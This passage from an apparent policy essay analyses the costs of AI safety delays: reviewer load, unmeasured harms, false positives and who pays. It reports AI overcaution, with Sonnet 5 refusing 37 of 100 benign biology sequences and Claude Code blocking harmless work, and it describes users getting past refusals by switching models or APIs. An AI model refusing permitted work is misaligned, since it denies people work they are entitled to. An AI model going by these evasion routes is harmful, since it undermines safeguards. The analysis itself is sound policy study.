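Published false positive rates can also leave out delays entirely. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a system that looks for malicious instructions hidden in the material an AI agent reads, and can allow an item, block it or hold it for a person to review. Its false positive rate is either 11.70 or 1.51 per cent, depending on how the researchers count held items. Neither rate shows that 68.5 per cent of all traffic in the same test went to a reviewer.

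Every request held for a waiting period counts as a delay, even if the company later releases it. The time to review it counts too. At ten minutes each, the example's 10,080 flagged requests would take 1,680 hours, or 42 working weeks, to review. OpenAI already seems to be short of reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny team cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. A promised two-hour wait can easily become two days if it depends on a review by such a team.

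The formula leaves out that a good reviewer can stop someone who has planned ahead, so the company no longer depends on impulses fading. If reviewers correctly stopped half of the 80 detected people, the delay would avert 2.4 harms instead of 1.5, under the same assumptions about substitution and whether the answer mattered. Reviewers could also release most legitimate requests early.

### What nobody has measured

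The evidence covers the start of the formula much better than the end.

| Input | Example | Nearest evidence | Still unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 in 10,000 | Signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of ChatGPT messages | How many of those users later harm themselves |
| Share detected | 80% | Company tests on sample conversations | Misses among users who later came to harm |
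| False positives | 1% | Rates for weapons detectors and over-refusal benchmarks | The rate for a detector of impulsive requests |
| Acting on impulse | 50% | Interviews with survivors of suicide attempts | The share among people who first ask an AI assistant |
| Intent fades | 63% | Repeated phone surveys of suicidal adults | Whether being made to wait changes how fast it fades |
| No answer elsewhere | 30% | Comparisons of different chatbots | What users do after one assistant delays them |
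| Answer would have mattered | 20% | Lawsuits and individual cases | How often the harm would have happened anyway |
| Harm from the pause | None | Accounts of users who confided only in a chatbot | How often a pause makes a crisis worse |

A company could fill some of these gaps with a randomised trial. It might delay half of the ambiguous requests that it would otherwise answer immediately, then count how many users returned, rephrased the question or gave up. It could also ask a sample of users the next day where they had gone for the answer. People who had used the answer to hurt someone wouldn't reply honestly, but many legitimate users would.

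Measuring the harm itself would be much harder. In the example, the delay reduces harm by 1.5 per cent, from 100 cases per million requests to 98.5. To detect such a small change reliably, a trial would need roughly 700 million requests in each group. The largest companies could collect that many requests quickly, but they don't know which of their users later die by suicide or attack someone. To find out, they would have to link conversations to death or police records, which would seriously intrude on users' privacy.

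### Getting the answer elsewhere

The strongest objection to delaying an AI answer is that the user may get one elsewhere. A search engine, a rival assistant or an open-weight model may provide an answer within seconds, and that answer can't be taken back once the user has read it.

Assistants differ enough in what they answer to make switching worthwhile. In March 2026, Cantor and colleagues asked five popular chatbots 30 questions about suicide. They put each question to each chatbot 100 times through the ordinary app and 100 times through the direct connection software developers use. On the questions clinicians had rated high-risk, the apps' rate of direct answers ranged from 18 to 85 per cent. A persistent user delayed by one app would therefore often have found a rival that answered.

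The same model can also give direct answers more often outside the company's own app. Across all five companies, 4.6 per cent of replies to the very-high-risk questions were direct answers in the apps, compared with 24.8 per cent through the APIs. Developers use these APIs to build many other products, including educational tools and video games. If a company puts a waiting period only in its own app, a user could avoid it by opening one of these products, perhaps without knowing that it used the same model.

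People switch models when a safeguard gets in their way, even if their aims are harmless. The technology writer Mike Loukides had run a saved routine in Claude Code every day for a couple of months before Claude Sonnet 5's safeguards flagged it as possible security work. The routine ran immediately on Anthropic's smaller Haiku model, and a very similar one ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

In a biology test reported in *BioFirewall* (2026), Sonnet 5 refused to assess 57 of 100 stand-ins for toxins and 37 of 100 benign sequences. Haiku 4.5 refused none, and DeepSeek-v4-flash, a Chinese model, refused none in the 141 cases it completed. Sonnet 5's refusals therefore did little to limit a user who could switch to one of the other models.

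Small, easily avoided obstacles have nevertheless mattered elsewhere. Smaller paracetamol packs probably saved lives in Britain, although anyone could visit a second shop, and gun waiting periods seem to prevent some suicides, although people can use other methods. Someone in a hot state may be tired, drunk or ambivalent, and may not look for a way around that a calm person would easily find.

People are probably more likely to go elsewhere when an AI answer is delayed than when access to medicines or guns is restricted, though nobody knows by how much. Someone buying a second pack of tablets has to walk to get it and might meet a friend or think again on the way, while opening another app doesn't require leaving the bedroom or talking to anyone.

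The formula can capture this as a race between the impulse fading and the user looking elsewhere. Suppose that an impulse lasts τ hours on average and that someone still feeling it would look elsewhere after an average of σ (sigma) hours. If either event is equally likely at any moment, the chance that the impulse fades first is

σ ÷ (σ + τ)

If an impulse typically lasts two hours, a user who would typically try another source after ten minutes has only an 8 per cent chance of calming down first. The chance is 33 per cent if they would typically hold out for an hour and 75 per cent if they would hold out for six. The example's assumptions about fading and substitution imply that people hold out for about half an hour. These percentages are upper limits, and a longer wait cannot raise them because the user will already have left.

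A company may achieve more by keeping the conversation open than by lengthening the wait, because a countdown leaves users with nothing to do but look for an answer elsewhere.

How much it matters that users can turn to other sources also depends on what the assistant adds. If a fact appears on thousands of websites, the assistant's answer is unlikely to matter, so delaying it makes legitimate users wait for very little protection. An assistant contributes much more when it adapts advice to the user's situation, fixes mistakes in a plan or encourages the user to go through with it. A search engine is a poor substitute for that help, though a rival assistant or an open-weight model may be a good one.

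The formula also treats a person who finds the answer elsewhere as no worse off, so it leaves out the risk that they switch to a more dangerous source.

### Who pays for the delays

The average cost of a delay looks low. If each harm averted is worth $13.7 million, as in the gun calculation, the delays in the example break even at a cost of about $2,100 per request. If 95 per cent of people find the answer elsewhere, the break-even cost falls to about $350. A two-hour wait for most answers costs much less than either figure. But the people detectors flag by mistake are not a random sample of users, and some lose far more than two hours of convenience.

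Experts are especially likely to face delays. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early weapons detector wrongly flagged 1.50 per cent of questions from a general chemistry test but 26.05 per cent from a much harder one. Larger detectors generally made fewer such mistakes, so the gap should narrow.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks 20 questions in a shift. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the pharmacist has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one delay. With a rate of 26 per cent, the pharmacist can expect about five delays and would very rarely have a shift without one. Even if such specialists send only 1 per cent of all requests, at the higher rate they would face about a quarter of the example's 10,000 delays.

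A false positive rate that is acceptable for a detector that triggers a banner may be far too high for one that triggers a delay. Anthropic's crisis detector for Claude is designed to flag fictional scenarios about suicide as well as signs that a real user may be suicidal. At present this barely disrupts a novelist's work, because Claude only displays a banner with sources of help and continues the conversation. If the company used the same detector to trigger a two-hour wait, a novelist writing a chapter about a character's suicide could lose an afternoon.

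Delays could also harm crisis workers and people looking for help. Cantor and colleagues found that all five chatbots always gave a direct answer to someone worried about a suicidal friend. But when a person having suicidal thoughts asked for advice, the Grok app gave no direct answer in 100 attempts. The same Grok model always answered through the developer API, so the app's safeguards rather than the model seem to have caused the problem. If similar wording triggered a delay, people trying to stay safe would have to wait for an answer.

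SC Media describes more than 30 user reports in April 2026 of Claude Code blocking apparently harmless work, including ordinary software development, structural biology and security teaching materials. One involved prompts in Russian. These complaints can't establish an error rate, but a company should check whether people who write in some languages wait more often than others.

Security staff may face a delay when it would do the most harm. When an AI agent attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, its security team tried to analyse the attack with models hosted by other companies. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), those models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Fortune (2026) quotes Delangue, the company's chief,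 as saying that open models let the team work "without asking anyone’s permission".

Hugging Face had the skill and hardware to run a large model itself. A small clinic under attack probably has neither and would have to wait. Switching to another model can therefore make a delay less fair as well as less useful, because capable attackers and well-equipped companies avoid the wait and it falls on people like a social worker with one approved program on an office computer.

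Delays could do the most harm to people in urgent danger. A woman preparing to leave a violent partner might ask how to tell whether he is tracking her phone, and a detector could mistake her question for a stalker's. A two-hour wait could leave her in the house when he comes home. If two of the example's 10,000 wrongly delayed users were harmed this way, that would outweigh the 1.5 harms averted. People in urgent danger are also more common among flagged requests than among ordinary ones, because descriptions of danger often use the same words as threats.
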